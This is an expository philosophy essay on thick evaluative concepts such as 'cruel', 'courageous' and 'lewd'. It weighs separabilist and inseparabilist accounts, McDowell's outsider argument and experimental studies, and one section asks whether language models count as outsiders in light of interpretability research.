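According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Jonathan Dancy proposes that evaluative concepts have practical relevance built in. The fact that a glass contains water matters to what someone should do only because of something else, such as thirst, whereas the fact that an act is courageous matters in itself. To understand a thick concept, a person must know both where it applies and what sorts of difference it can make. Rudeness, for example, is usually out of place but sometimes harmless and occasionally appropriate. The proposal faces two objections. First, some philosophers, including Williams, think that nothing gives a person a reason to act unless it connects with that person's motives. If they are right, courage is no more relevant in itself than water. Second, "chaste" seems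 to have no built-in relevance for people who reject the sexual morality behind it.

Roberts gives the most detailed account of an undivided concept, using "tactful" as the example. An act is tactful because it has features of a certain sort. We may be able to say roughly what sort, perhaps that they involve concern for other people's feelings, but tactful acts share no factual pattern. These features make the act *tactful*, which is different from making it good. People can determine which features do this only by evaluating each case, and no general rule settles this in advance. Slipping out of a conversation unnoticed can be tactful, and so can staying and drawing attention to oneself. Interrupting someone is often impolite, but it may be tactful if it saves the speaker from a blunder.

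The second condition is the most surprising. Roberts's inseparabilist says that calling an act tactful is already an evaluation, and that whether that particular piece of tact was good, bad or neither is a further question. Most people assume instead that calling an act tactful evaluates it by implying that it is good in some way. Without that implication, separabilists lose the thin part they hoped to extract, but inseparabilists need another account of what makes a concept evaluative. Roberts suggests starting with the kind of disagreement the concept produces, which people cannot settle just by agreeing on a definition, but she does not work this out in detail.

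Kirchin regards thick concepts as wholly evaluative and only more specific than thin ones. He thinks even saying that they unite fact and value is a mistake, because it suggests the two were once separate. His view removes the contradiction, since there is nothing to combine, but only by widening the meaning of "evaluative". A separabilist will ask what the extra specificity consists of, if not factual information.

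These accounts all describe what a concept would be like if it combined fact and value inseparably. Their defenders need a further argument to show that "cruel" is such a concept, and McDowell's depends on the outsider premise.

### Could an outsider succeed?

The most obvious way for an outsider to judge new cases is to compare them with old ones, as children do when they learn to recognise dogs without a definition. If shapelessness is true, this method will fail for "cruel", because the only similarities that matter are evaluative. But a defender of the outsider premise cannot simply assume shapelessness, because it is at least as controversial as the premise.

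Kirchin, who is on the inseparabilist side, has examined whether anything else supports it. If there were only 20,005 ways for an act to be kind, a patient outsider could eventually list them all, so outrunning requires infinitely many ways. Infinitely many kind acts would not be enough, since they might all be kind in one of a few ways. Kirchin can find no evidence for infinitely many ways except stories like the one about the chocolate. These persuade people that the exceptions will never end only if they already doubt that a factual description could capture kindness. Kirchin concludes that the stories show at most that evaluative concepts could be shapeless, not that they are or even probably are. Roberts also says that there is no knockdown argument on either side, and McDowell claimed only to be removing a prejudice against the idea.

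An outsider might also find a factual equivalent by investigation. People used the word "water" competently for thousands of years before chemists discovered that water is H2O. "H2O" applies to the same substance as "water", though nobody could have learned this by thinking about the word's meaning. Similarly, psychologists might one day discover a complicated pattern of intentions and effects that is present in all cruel acts and no others, and an outsider could then learn to detect it. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that the outsider premise has to rule out this possibility too, which is why the definition of shapelessness covers similarities that are not part of a word's meaning.

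The comparison with water is imperfect because chemists could collect samples without making value judgements, whereas the psychologists would need insiders to tell them which acts were cruel. But this only shows that outsiders could not make the discovery alone. They might still be able to use it once somebody had made it.

Väyrynen objects instead that outrunning may have nothing to do with value. He argues that "painful" is not an evaluative word, yet it seems just as hard to say which new experiences are painful without relying on an understanding of pain. Philosophers have also found it notoriously difficult to define "horse" and "red" in independent terms. Even some biological terms for body parts seem to resist such definition, because a structure can keep its role in development when the genes underlying it change. So if the outsider cannot master "cruel", the reason may be that few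 words have an equivalent in other terms.

A follower of McDowell could welcome this result, since McDowell argued that even continuing a series of numbers depends on inclinations people acquire when taught the rule. But Väyrynen's point still weakens the case for inseparability. It suggests that the outsider premise could be true of "cruel" for the same reason that a similar premise is true of "painful", and nobody thinks "painful" fuses fact and value just because it is hard to define.

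The outsider premise is plausible as a claim about what people can do in practice, since nobody has produced a convincing factual equivalent for "cruel", but it remains unproven as a claim about what is possible in principle. Even the practical claim is a problem for anyone who hopes to give an assistant a short factual definition of cruelty. *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (2023) observes that explicating thick concepts requires assuming that their descriptive and evaluative components can be separated.

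### Is a language model an outsider?

Language models can be very good at predicting people's moral judgements. In *Value Entanglement*, Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) asked models to rate sentences about acts ranging from donating a kidney to selling counterfeit cancer drugs. The ratings from Qwen2.5 7B, a fairly small model, correlated at 0.97 with human participants' average ratings, where 1 would be a perfect match. If such a model has no moral outlook, it may seem to have done what McDowell thought no outsider could do.

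A model's accurate use of "cruel" does not show that it has found a purely factual pattern, because it did not learn from factual descriptions alone. Its training text contains enormous numbers of evaluations by insiders, who call acts cruel, explain why, argue about borderline cases, apologise and refuse to forgive. McDowell's outsider may observe which acts the insiders call cruel, but she has to work out which other acts count as cruel from the facts, without drawing on the insiders' outlook. A model can learn from a novel that the narrator finds a remark unforgivable, and use this to predict whether readers would call a similar remark cruel.

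It does not show that the model understands cruelty as people do, either. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) warns against inferring moral understanding or concern from successful answers about moral situations. However, the outsider premise does not require concern. An anthropologist who can imagine the locals' disapproval no longer counts as an outsider, even if she feels none herself. Similarly, a model might represent how people evaluate an act and use that information without caring about anything. It is unclear whether this would amount to understanding the concept's evaluative point, because McDowell was thinking of human learners, who rarely have so much information about an outlook without being able to imagine holding it.

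A trained model takes in text and produces a verdict, and nothing in its arithmetic is a value judgement, so someone might argue that the model is itself the factual description. But descriptive equivalence requires a description that people can understand independently, and nobody can read billions of numbers as an account of what cruel acts have in common. Kirchin allows that an insider who could write lists without limit could spell out kindness in factual terms, because she would be translating what she already understood. The model's numbers may be a similar translation, since they come from training on people's evaluations.

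A better test would use a model whose training text contained no evaluations. Researchers would have to remove words such as "cruel" and "bad", and also praise, blame, apologies and punishments. They could then give the model factual descriptions of acts and label the cruel ones with an invented word, such as "glim". They would test it on new acts where superficial similarities are misleading, as in the chocolate example, and compare it with a model that had the same labels but ordinary training text. If the filtered model did equally well across a wide range of cases, that would be strong evidence against the outsider premise.

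Failure would be harder to interpret, because the filtering might also remove much of what the model needs to know about people's feelings and wishes, or the model might need more examples. Väyrynen's argument suggests running the same test with "painful" as a control. If the filtered model failed on both words, its failure on "cruel" would not show that value was what it lacked. Even a clear failure by one model would not establish the outsider premise, which says that no learner could succeed.

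A cheaper experiment would interfere with an ordinary model's representation of moral value. Models represent text as long lists of numbers called activations, and a property such as moral goodness often corresponds roughly to a direction in them. Researchers could alter the activations along this direction and see whether the model still applied "cruel" correctly to new cases. If it did, that would suggest that it was relying on other information, although it might instead be using a second representation of moral value that the researchers had missed.

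Cho and colleagues did something similar with judgements of grammar and price. They wrote 17 sentences about moral and immoral acts and made four versions of each, with increasing numbers of grammatical errors. People's ratings of grammar had almost no correlation with their moral ratings (0.05), but for Qwen2.5 7B the correlation was 0.46. On a scale from −10 to 10, the model rated the grammar of a correct sentence about abandoning one's children at a rest stop at −3.77, and that of one about spending retirement savings on clean water for villages at 9.29. Several other open models made the same mistake, but the closed ones did not. Judgements of price were worse, and in both open and closed models they often depended partly on whether the sentence described a good or a bad act.

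The researchers then found a moral direction by comparing the average activations for 48 good acts and 48 bad ones. Erasing the activations along this direction did not work reliably, so they reversed them instead, and the models' ratings of grammar and price became more accurate. So these models have a representation of moral value that influences even judgements that have nothing to do with morality. It may well also influence their use of "cruel", but Cho and colleagues did not test thick terms.

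Looking inside a model may not show whether a thick concept has separate parts. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) describes training probes, which are simple classifiers that read a property from a model's activations, for six moral categories, including care versus harm and loyalty versus betrayal. The probes' directions overlapped more than those for a comparable set of non-moral concepts, but they did not merge into one. A separabilist might take the shared component to be thin evaluation and the rest to be description. Kirchin could equally say that cruelty and betrayal are two specific kinds of evaluation, so we would expect them to have something in common.

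Such patterns may also reflect which words tend to occur together more than they reflect concepts. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) repeated some analyses of language models using static word embeddings, a much simpler technique that gives each word one fixed list of numbers based on the words that appear near it, and found some of the same patterns. "Cruel" and "betrayal" both often appear near words of condemnation, so their directions might overlap for that reason alone, whether or not either concept has a separate evaluative part.

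## Analyses that separate the parts without a neutral definition

McDowell's argument refutes separability only if every concept with separate factual and evaluative parts must contain a factual description that determines by itself what the concept applies to. Separabilists can reject that premise and accept the rest of the argument. They think the factual part may do no more than narrow the candidates, and that the evaluative part determines which ones qualify.

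### A description with approval added

On R. M. Hare's analysis, the factual part of a thick word settles what the word applies to, and the speaker adds approval or disapproval. This analysis works best for slurs. "Kraut" applies to all Germans and expresses contempt for them. Kirchin discusses an example from the British philosopher Simon Blackburn, in which slim teenagers begin to say "fat" in a tone of disgust. If the habit spreads, they in effect have a new word, which Blackburn writes as "fat↓". People who don't share the disgust can still tell who the teenagers mean.

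The analysis also explains why the same description can go with different attitudes. "Industrious" is usually praise, but a supervisor might say it with regret about a student who works too hard to see the larger problem.

Philippa Foot argued in 1958 that some facts commit people to value judgements. She thought that anyone who accepts that a remark causes offence by indicating a lack of respect must accept that it is rude, and so condemn it. Hare replied that, by the same reasoning, anyone who accepts that a man is German would have to accept that a slur for Germans applies to him, and so despise him. We can avoid the contempt by saying "German" instead of the slur. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hare conceded that ordinary thick words rarely have a neutral substitute like this, but thought one was always possible. McDowell's example of the outsider casts doubt on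 whether one always is.

Elstein and Hurka (2009) point out in *From thick to thin* that the simple analysis also has trouble explaining disagreement. Suppose an egalitarian thinks that just distributions are equal ones, and a desert theorist thinks that they give people what they merit. On the simple analysis, "just" means "equal, and good for being so" to the egalitarian and "proportional to merit, and good for being so" to the desert theorist. They can still disagree about what makes a distribution good, but not about whether a single concept of justice applies to it, as they seem to. The objection is not decisive, since people can also disagree about how to use a word, but an analysis that gives them a shared concept explains the dispute more simply.

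Blackburn wrote in 2013 that, as far as he knew, nobody still applied the simple model to words like "cruel" or "courageous". He proposed a looser separation, with "pig-headed" as the example. When we call someone pig-headed, we describe them as firm and disinclined to change their mind under argument, and we judge that they are unduly so. People who disagree about when firmness becomes excessive will apply the word to different people. The two parts are still distinct, because we can ask how firm someone is without asking whether that is too firm.

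### Bad because of this particular instance

In 1992 Stephan Burton proposed that a thick term means "good (or bad) in virtue of some particular instance of" a described feature. "Selfish" would mean roughly "bad in virtue of some particular instance of putting oneself before others". The description alone does not determine whether the word applies, because not every instance of putting oneself first is bad.

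The same pattern fits "nosy", which would mean "bad in virtue of some particular instance of asking about someone's private affairs". A doctor who asks a patient how much he drinks and a neighbour who asks him the same thing are both asking about his private affairs, but only the neighbour is nosy. An outsider who could recognise questions about private affairs but couldn't tell which were bad would call the doctor nosy too.

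The main objection is that the analysis may be circular. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the questions of what determines which details of an instance matter, and whether anyone could grasp them without already understanding the thick word. Suppose a blackmailer asks the man about his drinking in order to threaten him later. The question is bad partly because it concerns something private, but "nosy" seems the wrong word for it. Burton could say that the question is not bad in the right way. But if "the right way" only means the way nosy questions are bad, the definition contains the word it is supposed to define.

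A separabilist can reply by independently describing the way in which an act is good or bad. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that a tactless act might be bad in a way "pertaining to manners", and a nosy question might be bad as an act of idle curiosity. Such a description may not always be available, but the encyclopedia points out that this wouldn't prove the concept has no parts, because a language may lack the words to state the analysis. This is a fair defence of separability as a theory, but it gives little help to someone who wants a usable definition, and the lack of an analysis isn't evidence that the parts exist either.

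### Leaving the good-making properties open

Elstein and Hurka offer two patterns of analysis. In the first, the meaning of a thick term says what general type of property makes a thing good or bad, but not which properties of that type do so. On their account, "x is distributively just" means roughly that:

1. x is good;
2. x has certain properties, which the definition does not name, that belong to distributions as distributions; and
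3. those properties make any distribution that has them good.

The second clause rules out helping a stranger as a case of distributive justice, because helping a stranger is not a distribution. It also rules out calling a distribution just on the grounds that generous people brought it about, since that is not a fact about how it divides things up. But the clause leaves open whether equality or merit is what matters, so the egalitarian and the desert theorist can share the concept and disagree about which properties make a distribution good. An outsider who knew only the factual part could identify distributions but could not tell which ones were just.

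The same analysis applies to "stingy". A stingy act is bad and has certain unspecified properties that make any act with them bad. These properties all concern how little a person gives compared with what they could give. Suppose a billionaire gives $10,000 to a hospital appeal that has already met its target. One observer calls this stingy because it is such a tiny share of the billionaire's wealth. Another disagrees, because they think giving little is bad only when someone goes without as a result. The observers agree about the money and about what "stingy" means, but disagree about what makes a small gift bad.

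Allan Gibbard gave an earlier analysis of this kind, and Jonathan Dancy objected that he could not understand the idea of "not enough descriptive meaning". Dancy argued that any amount of descriptive meaning could be the whole meaning of some neutral word. Elstein and Hurka agree, but deny that this is a problem. The descriptive part of "distributively just" picks out all distributions, which is a larger set than the just ones.

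A more difficult problem is that a distribution can be good for reasons unrelated to justice. Tiles spread evenly over a wall may look better than tiles crowded into one corner because of how they are distributed, but the even distribution is not just. Elstein and Hurka provide part of a reply. They say that it would be a misuse of "unjust" to call it unjust that some people have hairier forearms than others, because justice concerns only the distribution of things that have value. Tiles have some value, so the definition would also have to say that the distribution is among people. This added condition is purely factual, so it does not make the definition circular. A separabilist who could exclude the tiles only by saying "good in the way that just distributions are good" would face Burton's problem again.

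### An evaluation inside the description

Elstein and Hurka think that words for virtues and vices usually need a second pattern, in which the description itself contains a value judgement. For many cases, "act x is courageous" means roughly that:

1. x is good;
2. x involves accepting harm, or the risk of harm, to oneself for the sake of goods that outweigh the harm; and
3. this feature makes any act that has it good.

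The first clause contains a *global* evaluation, which applies to everything the word covers. The second contains an *embedded* evaluation of what the person hopes to achieve. On this account, the Spartans who died at Thermopylae were courageous because preserving Greek civilisation was worth more than their lives, while someone who dies refusing to give a robber a nickel is only foolhardy. A person can decide whether Greek civilisation was worth preserving without having any view about courage, and the answer also matters to other questions, such as whether other people should have sent money.

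People who disagree about the evaluation built into a word will apply the word differently. Elstein and Hurka imagine an employee who sacrifices her career to make a purely symbolic protest against something her company has done. She may be courageous if symbolic acts have value in themselves, but she is foolhardy if only results matter.

"Wasteful" also fits this pattern. To call an act wasteful is to say that it is bad because it uses up something valuable for the sake of something worth less, and that any act that does this is bad. If a town spends $200,000 on fireworks, an accountant can establish the cost and the attendance, but whether the display was wasteful depends on whether the evening's shared enjoyment was worth as much as what else the town could have bought.

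The pattern also helps with "cruel". An act can cause pain without being cruel, as in Margaret Little's example of a spinal tap. The American philosopher Hilary Putnam gave an example of the reverse. Someone who debauches a young person to stop them fulfilling a great talent may be extremely cruel even if the victim never feels obvious pain. Putnam thought separabilists could not account for such cases. Elstein and Hurka reply that cruelty involves causing some *evil*, either out of a desire for it or with indifference to it. The loss of a great talent may be an evil even when it causes no pain.

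This analysis clarifies the case of the man who joked about his colleague's stammer. The colleague's humiliation is an evil, and the man did not want it, so the joke was cruel only if he was indifferent to it. Perhaps he did not bother to think about it but would have been sorry if he had. The definition does not settle whether that counts as indifference, so someone applying it still has to decide how much thought people owe to one another's feelings.

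### Telling courage from recklessness

The embedded evaluation lets separabilists explain simply how courage differs from recklessness or foolhardiness. All three involve facing danger, but only courage requires a cause good enough to justify the risk. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy doubts that this favours separability, because inseparabilists can also say that courage requires a good enough cause, as long as they deny that this requirement is a component of the concept.

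Inseparabilists can also question whether the embedded judgement is independent. Perhaps we cannot tell whether a goal is good in the way that matters to courage until we know whether pursuing it would be courageous. The definition would then be circular, because the thick judgement would come first. Elstein and Hurka reply that this would split "good" into many unrelated notions. A person could know that a goal was worth dying for and still have no idea whether it was worth sticking to despite distractions, since that would be a question about integrity. We would also have no explanation of why people who die courageously for a cause would show integrity by refusing a bribe to abandon it, which is easy to explain if both virtues depend on how good the cause is.

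That is a strong reply, but it does not show that the embedded judgement and the facts together determine what is courageous. A woman who drives to visit a sick friend accepts a small risk of dying in a crash for a good that outweighs it. She meets the second condition, yet nobody would call the drive courageous. A separabilist can add that the risk must be serious or hard to face. Elstein and Hurka describe their definitions as sketches and expect many of them to need further evaluative judgements. They challenge their opponents to name a judgement that a fuller definition could not include. An inseparabilist will suspect that the additions never end, and that people find each one by drawing on an understanding of courage they already have.

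Brent Kyle's Expansion View, published in 2020, holds that thick concepts are *expanded contents* of thin terms. The listener expands "ready" in "Chuck is ready" by filling in what Chuck is ready for, which might give "ready to party" or "ready for work". Similarly, "admirable" is "worthy" expanded to "worthy of admiration", and "kind" is roughly "good" expanded to "good to someone as an end", meaning for that person's own sake. "Hospitable" might be "good to guests". Its parts are separate, but neither is a factual description of hospitable people, because taking away "good" leaves only "to guests".

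Kyle's rough analysis of "courageous" is "true to a good cause despite risk". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that many reckless acts also fit this description. One example is a man running back into a burning house to save a neighbour's dog when firefighters are already carrying it out. One reply is to change "despite risk" to "despite a risk worth taking". This excludes the dog rescue and need not be circular, since people also judge whether risks are worth taking when courage isn't involved, as with investments. But it relies on the same embedded judgement as Elstein and Hurka's definition, so the same doubts arise about whether the list of additions is complete.

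### Criticising the word "cute"

Blackburn gives a moral argument for separating the parts. He thinks when people call a grown woman "cute", they are responding to an infantile, unthreatening appearance or to signs of willingness to be subservient. Men respond with admiration or desire, and women with envy or imitation. Blackburn objects to this response, and he thinks we can state the objection only if we distinguish what people respond to from how they respond. If all we can say is that these people perceive cuteness and react to it appropriately, we cannot explain what is wrong with them. He suspects talk of special perceptions, open only to people brought up with the concept, protects complacent attitudes from criticism.

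Inseparabilists can reply that a concept without separate parts may still have factual implications. Calling a woman "cute" can imply that something about her appearance is childlike and unthreatening, even if no factual description covers exactly the women people call "cute". A critic can then argue that no such feature makes admiration an appropriate response to an adult. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that inseparabilists must still reconcile this reply with their account of how thick concepts evaluate.

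The reply seems to answer Blackburn. Critics must be able to say roughly what people are responding to, but they do not need a complete definition. They can also point to the word's effects. For example, a manager who finds an employee cute may not take her advice seriously. Blackburn's argument does count against anyone who holds that outsiders can say nothing factual about what a thick word applies to, but inseparabilists need not hold that.

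### Why a factual checklist falls short

Elstein and Hurka grant that nobody can determine what the important thick concepts apply to without making some evaluations. Blackburn's account of "pig-headed" implies the same about that word, and inseparabilists have always held this view. So on the strongest separabilist and inseparabilist theories, a purely factual checklist will not reproduce how people use many thick words.

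Suppose a developer tells an assistant to call a remark cruel if it causes foreseeable distress, except where the distress serves a greater good. The assistant would then have to judge what counts as a greater good.

A checklist can appear to avoid this problem if its author has already made the value judgement. Elstein and Hurka assume that if one distribution is just, any other with the same factual properties is just too. They therefore think that all just distributions, and no others, share some property, though we cannot learn which property from the meaning of "just". If egalitarians are right, that property is equality, and an assistant that checked only for equal shares would always be correct. But the checklist's author would first have had to decide that egalitarians were right, and a desert theorist using the assistant would receive egalitarian verdicts presented as facts.

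It also matters whether the assistant is reporting other people's use of a word or using it in its own voice. If a user asks which novels Victorian critics would have called lewd, the assistant needs to know what those critics disapproved of, which is a matter of history. If the user asks whether a new film is lewd, knowing what various groups disapprove of does not answer the question.

The two camps differ over whether the assistant can state its value judgement separately from the facts. Suppose a user asks whether a woman was courageous to swim out to a drowning stranger. If Elstein and Hurka are right, the assistant can say how dangerous the water was and what chance she had of saving him, and then ask whether that chance was worth the danger. A user who disagrees can see whether the dispute is about the facts or about what they justify. If Roberts or Kirchin is right, the assistant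 can still give the danger and the stranger's life as reasons, but there may be no list of facts and thin judgements that adds up to the verdict. The assistant has to use the concept of courage itself to judge whether the swim was courageous.

Researchers could test whether judgements of courage can be separated into parts by giving two groups of people the same stories about dangerous acts. One group would rate how great each risk was, how likely the act was to succeed and whether the goal justified the risk. The other would say only whether the act was courageous. The researchers would use some of the stories to fit a formula that predicts the second group's verdicts from the first group's ratings, then test it on the rest. If the formula predicted well, an assistant could reasonably set out its judgement in those steps, even if philosophers still disagreed about the structure of the concept.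 If it predicted poorly, the parts might be inseparable, or the researchers might have asked the wrong questions.

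## Whether the value judgement lies in the word or in its use

Elstein and Hurka's definition of "courageous" begins with "x is good", so they treat praise as part of the word's meaning. Inseparabilists agree that evaluation belongs to the meaning of thick terms, but deny that it is a distinct part of that meaning. Other philosophers think the praise or blame comes from how people use these words. On their view, "cruel" describes an act, and listeners hear condemnation in it because people who call acts cruel nearly always condemn them.

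The disagreement matters when someone asks a question using a word tied to values the person answering may not share. Suppose a user asks whether a woman in a novel is chaste, and the assistant says no. Most readers will think the assistant has criticised her and accepts sexual restraint as a fair thing to judge her by, even though it has not praised her for it.

### Meaning, implication and presupposition

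On the *semantic view*, "that was cruel" is true only if the act was bad in some way. Kyle (2013), in *How Are Thick Terms Evaluative?*, argues that "generous" entails "good in a way" much as "bachelor" entails "unmarried". The claim is modest, since a generous person can still be bad overall. Pekka Väyrynen, though one of this view's main critics, describes it in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy as the most widely accepted.

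The rival views start from the fact that speakers convey more than their sentences strictly state. There are several ways of doing this:

- *Conversational implicature.* Someone who answers an invitation to a party with "I have to work" suggests that she isn't coming. Listeners work this out from the situation, and she can add that she will come anyway.
- *Conventional implicature.* "Shaq is tall but agile" suggests that tall people are not usually agile. The suggestion comes from the word "but", and "tall and agile" would be true in exactly the same circumstances.
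- *Presupposition.* "I don't regret joining the party" takes it for granted that the speaker joined.

Simon Blackburn has sometimes suggested that thick terms evaluate by conversational implicature. Bianca Cepollaro and Isidora Stojanovic argued in 2016 that they evaluate by presupposition, so a person who calls a show lewd takes for granted that such shows are bad in a way. In *The Lewd, the Rude and the Nasty* (2013), Väyrynen proposed that the evaluation is normally "not at issue". The speaker's main point is to describe the show, while the judgement stays in the background. Listeners pick it up because they know that most people who use the word share it. Unlike with a standard presupposition, listeners don't have to go along with the judgement for the remark to be appropriate.

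### Generous, but not good in any way

The main evidence for the semantic view is that some sentences sound contradictory. "Nancy is generous, and she's not good in any way" is very odd, although each half is fine alone. Kyle adds that "Nancy is generous, and she's good in a way" sounds redundant. By contrast, speakers can state a conversational implicature without redundancy or deny it without contradiction. After saying "Some students attended", a teacher can add "but not all" or "in fact, all of them did". Speakers can often state conventional implicatures without redundancy too, as in "Smith hasn't arrived yet, but he is expected".

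Kyle argues against presupposition with an example conversation. Bob, who admires Nancy for being careful with money, says that she is neither generous nor selfish. He is not taking it for granted that generosity is good. If Sue replies that Nancy *is* generous and isn't good in any way, her reply still sounds wrong, so Kyle concludes that presupposition cannot explain why. The example does not settle the question, because Sue's use of the word might introduce a presupposition that Bob's did not.

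An obvious objection is that Scrooge could say "Nancy is generous, and she's not good in any way" to like-minded friends without sounding odd. Kyle replies that what counts as "a way" depends on the conversation. When a clerk at a bus station says there isn't any way to get from Ithaca to New Haven, he means by bus, and a clerk at a gas station can still truly say that there is a way, by car. People who despise thieves may not count being a good thief as a way of being good, and Scrooge's friends do not count being generous as one either. This reply is reasonable, but the theory is harder to test because Kyle does not specify exactly in which conversations "generous" entails "good in a way".

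Critics have also pointed to words that can praise in one use and criticise in another. "Frugal" is usually praise, but Blackburn notes that it is a criticism of someone whose main job is dispensing hospitality. R. M. Hare imagined a person who found an act fun because it was cruel. *Thick Concepts and Variability* (Väyrynen 2011) examines the argument that such reversals refute semantic views. The Stanford Encyclopedia treats the reversals as compatible with those views. A guest who complains of a frugal host can still think that frugality is good in a way, for instance when someone is paying off a debt. Words like "unorthodox" do cause trouble for Kyle's argument, because it doesn't sound odd to say that Max is unorthodox and not bad in any way, or unorthodox and not good in any way. Kyle accepts that the argument may not extend to such words.

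### "Is Isolde chaste?"

The strongest evidence against the semantic view comes from people who reject the judgement behind a word. Someone who sees nothing good in sexual restraint as such will not say "Isolde is chaste". If the praise were part of the word's meaning, she should be willing to say "Isolde isn't chaste", since that would deny the praise. Yet she will usually avoid that sentence too, along with "Is Isolde chaste?", "Isolde might be chaste" and "If Isolde is chaste, so is Tristan". None of these sentences asserts that Isolde is chaste, but they all still seem to convey approval of chastity. Linguists call this *projection*. It is typical of presuppositions, such as the assumption in "Do you regret joining the party?" that the listener joined.

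Kyle explains the reluctance differently. "Smith is not happy" usually suggests that Smith is unhappy, which is stronger than what it states. Similarly, "not chaste" suggests "unchaste", and someone who rejects the whole scale does not want to place Isolde at the bottom of it. Kyle's example is Oscar Wilde, whom the barrister Edward Carson pressed in court in 1895 to say whether he considered a story blasphemous. A plain "no" might have implied that the story was somewhat reverent. Sentences with "if" and "might" suggest that the speaker thinks Isolde could turn out to be chaste, which someone who thinks nothing deserves the word will not want to imply. Kyle also doubts that the reluctance is very strong in these cases, since a sceptic playing devil's advocate with a pious friend might use such sentences freely.

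Matti Eklund has suggested another defence, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia. "Chaste" might mean that a person is good in a certain way and also signal that the speaker approves of judging people in that way. Only the signal would remain when the word is used in a question or a denial.

Both defences have more difficulty with sentences that set the evaluation aside. In one of Väyrynen's examples, a speaker says that whether or not a show by Madonna is lewd, explicit sexual display doesn't make it bad. Eklund imagines someone who enjoyed a carnival but felt something was missing because it wasn't lewd, and hopes it will be next year. If "lewd" meant "bad in a way", this person would be hoping for a worse carnival. A defender of the semantic view can say that the speaker isn't using the word literally, but the remark doesn't sound like a joke or a metaphor. Eklund has also explored the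 more radical idea that words like "chaste" have inconsistent meanings, so that "Isolde is chaste" entails that her restraint makes her good, even though restraint doesn't make the people the word applies to good.

The carnival remark is good evidence about "lewd", but it doesn't justify a conclusion about every thick term. Väyrynen argues that someone could in principle object to almost any of them. However, few people actually object to "cruel", and a natural remark in which it carries no blame is much harder to imagine. The evaluation could be part of what some words mean, but only something people usually convey when they use others.

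Väyrynen's view would also leave McDowell's question about the outsider open, even if it is correct and no thick word has an evaluative meaning. Eklund (2014) points out in *Thickness and Evaluation* that the view is about words. A person who overhears the name "Bob" can use it to refer to Bob without having met him. In the same way, people might use "lewd" correctly only because others in their community have an outlook that lets them recognise lewdness.

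### From "rude" to "lewd"

Philippa Foot's inference from "causes offence by indicating a lack of respect" to "rude" shows why the location of the judgement matters. Hare's reply relied on a slur, but the Stanford Encyclopedia gives a parallel that avoids the question of whether slurs are thick terms:

1. The dance is an overt sexual display.
2. So the dance is lewd.
3. So the dance is bad in a way.

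Many people accept the first statement and reject the last without contradicting themselves, so one of the steps must fail. On the semantic view, the second statement does not follow from the first, because the second includes the claim that the dance is bad. On Väyrynen's view, the third does not follow from the second, because "lewd" only suggests badness. The same choice applies to Foot's inference about rudeness, though it is less noticeable there because most people disapprove of rudeness.

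A person's refusal to call a dance lewd does not show that the word is false of it, since they may only want to avoid what listeners would infer. Foot compared such a person to someone who admits that a fruit is a dried plum but will not call it a prune, even though it is one.

Philosophers call a thick concept *objectionable* if it embodies values that people ought to reject. Common examples are "chaste", "lewd", "blasphemous" and "sinful". A capitalist who sees nothing wrong with selfishness might add "selfish", at least in its usual negative use. No list of such concepts can be neutral, because deciding which values people ought to reject is itself a value judgement.

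Suppose an atheist thinks that mocking a god wrongs nobody, and a friend asks whether a cartoon of a god is blasphemous. If blasphemy is bad by definition, nothing is blasphemous in the atheist's view, and "no" is correct. If the badness is only implied, the cartoon may well be blasphemous and "no" may be false. On both theories, "no" on its own is misleading, because the friend will probably conclude that the cartoon is respectful, or at least that blasphemy would have been a fault.

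### Asking speakers what sounds contradictory

Philosophers on both sides have relied mainly on their own sense of what sounds odd. Willemsen and Reuter (2021), in *Separating the evaluative from the descriptive*, instead recruited 868 native English speakers online and analysed answers from 779 who passed a short training in what "contradict" means. They tested six negative adjectives (cowardly, cruel, manipulative, rude, selfish and vicious) and six positive ones (compassionate, courageous, friendly, generous, honest and virtuous).

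Participants read sentences in which a speaker described someone with a word such as "rude" and then denied saying anything negative. They rated whether the speaker contradicted herself, from 1 (definitely not) to 9 (definitely yes). Other groups rated sentences in which the speaker took back a conversational implicature or part of a word's meaning.

| What the speaker took back | Average rating |
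|---|---|
| An implicature that depends on the situation | 2.70 |
| A common implicature, such as that "some of the cookies" means not all | 3.04 |
| Praise of someone's behaviour | 5.98 |
| Praise of someone's character | 6.22 |
| Criticism of someone's character | 7.21 |
| Criticism of someone's behaviour | 7.29 |
| Part of a word's meaning, such as that a couch is furniture | 7.33 |

These results count against the idea that thick terms convey evaluations by conversational implicature. They fit the semantic view better, though not perfectly, because taking back an evaluation was on average slightly less contradictory than taking back part of a word's meaning. That small gap is only weak evidence against the semantic view, since the average for meaning comes from just four items, whose scores ranged from 6.10 to 8.14.

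The experiment cannot decide between the semantic view and most of its current rivals. Presuppositions and conventional implicatures are also hard to take back directly, and Väyrynen says the same of the background judgements he describes. Willemsen and Reuter also left out words connected with religion and sexual morality, because many people reject the judgements behind them. Väyrynen's argument relies mainly on those words.

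In a commentary on an essay by Willemsen, in *Metaethics and Experimental Philosophy*, Cepollaro notes that each side can explain the part of the result that seems to count against it. A semantic theorist can say that listeners try hard to find a non-literal reading of a sentence that would otherwise be contradictory. A pragmatic theorist can say that the evaluation is so routine that people find it hard to ignore.

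Willemsen's essay also describes a study with Judith Martens in which a speaker called Jim's behaviour cruel but denied saying that he should have acted differently. The average rating was below the midpoint for every thick term they tested. So people seem to tie "cruel" much more closely to "bad" than to "he should have acted differently".

### Is praise easier to take back than blame?

Every negative adjective in Willemsen and Reuter's study received a higher rating than the positive one paired with it. For behaviour, "cruel" averaged 8.05 and "honest" 5.12. No philosophical theory had predicted this difference, which the researchers call the *polarity effect*.

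Willemsen, Baumgartner and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluative Deflation, Social Expectations, and the Zone of Moral Indifference*, explain this difference between positive and negative words by what people expect of each other. A cashier who hands over the right change is honest, but nobody would praise her for it. A taxi driver who returns a wallet full of cash is also honest, and calling him honest is a compliment. Positive words therefore have a weak use, for behaviour that is merely decent, and negative words have no such use because people are not expected to be a little cruel. In one of their experiments, participants thought a speaker who used a positive word meant little or no praise when the behaviour only met expectations, and a good deal of praise when it exceeded them.

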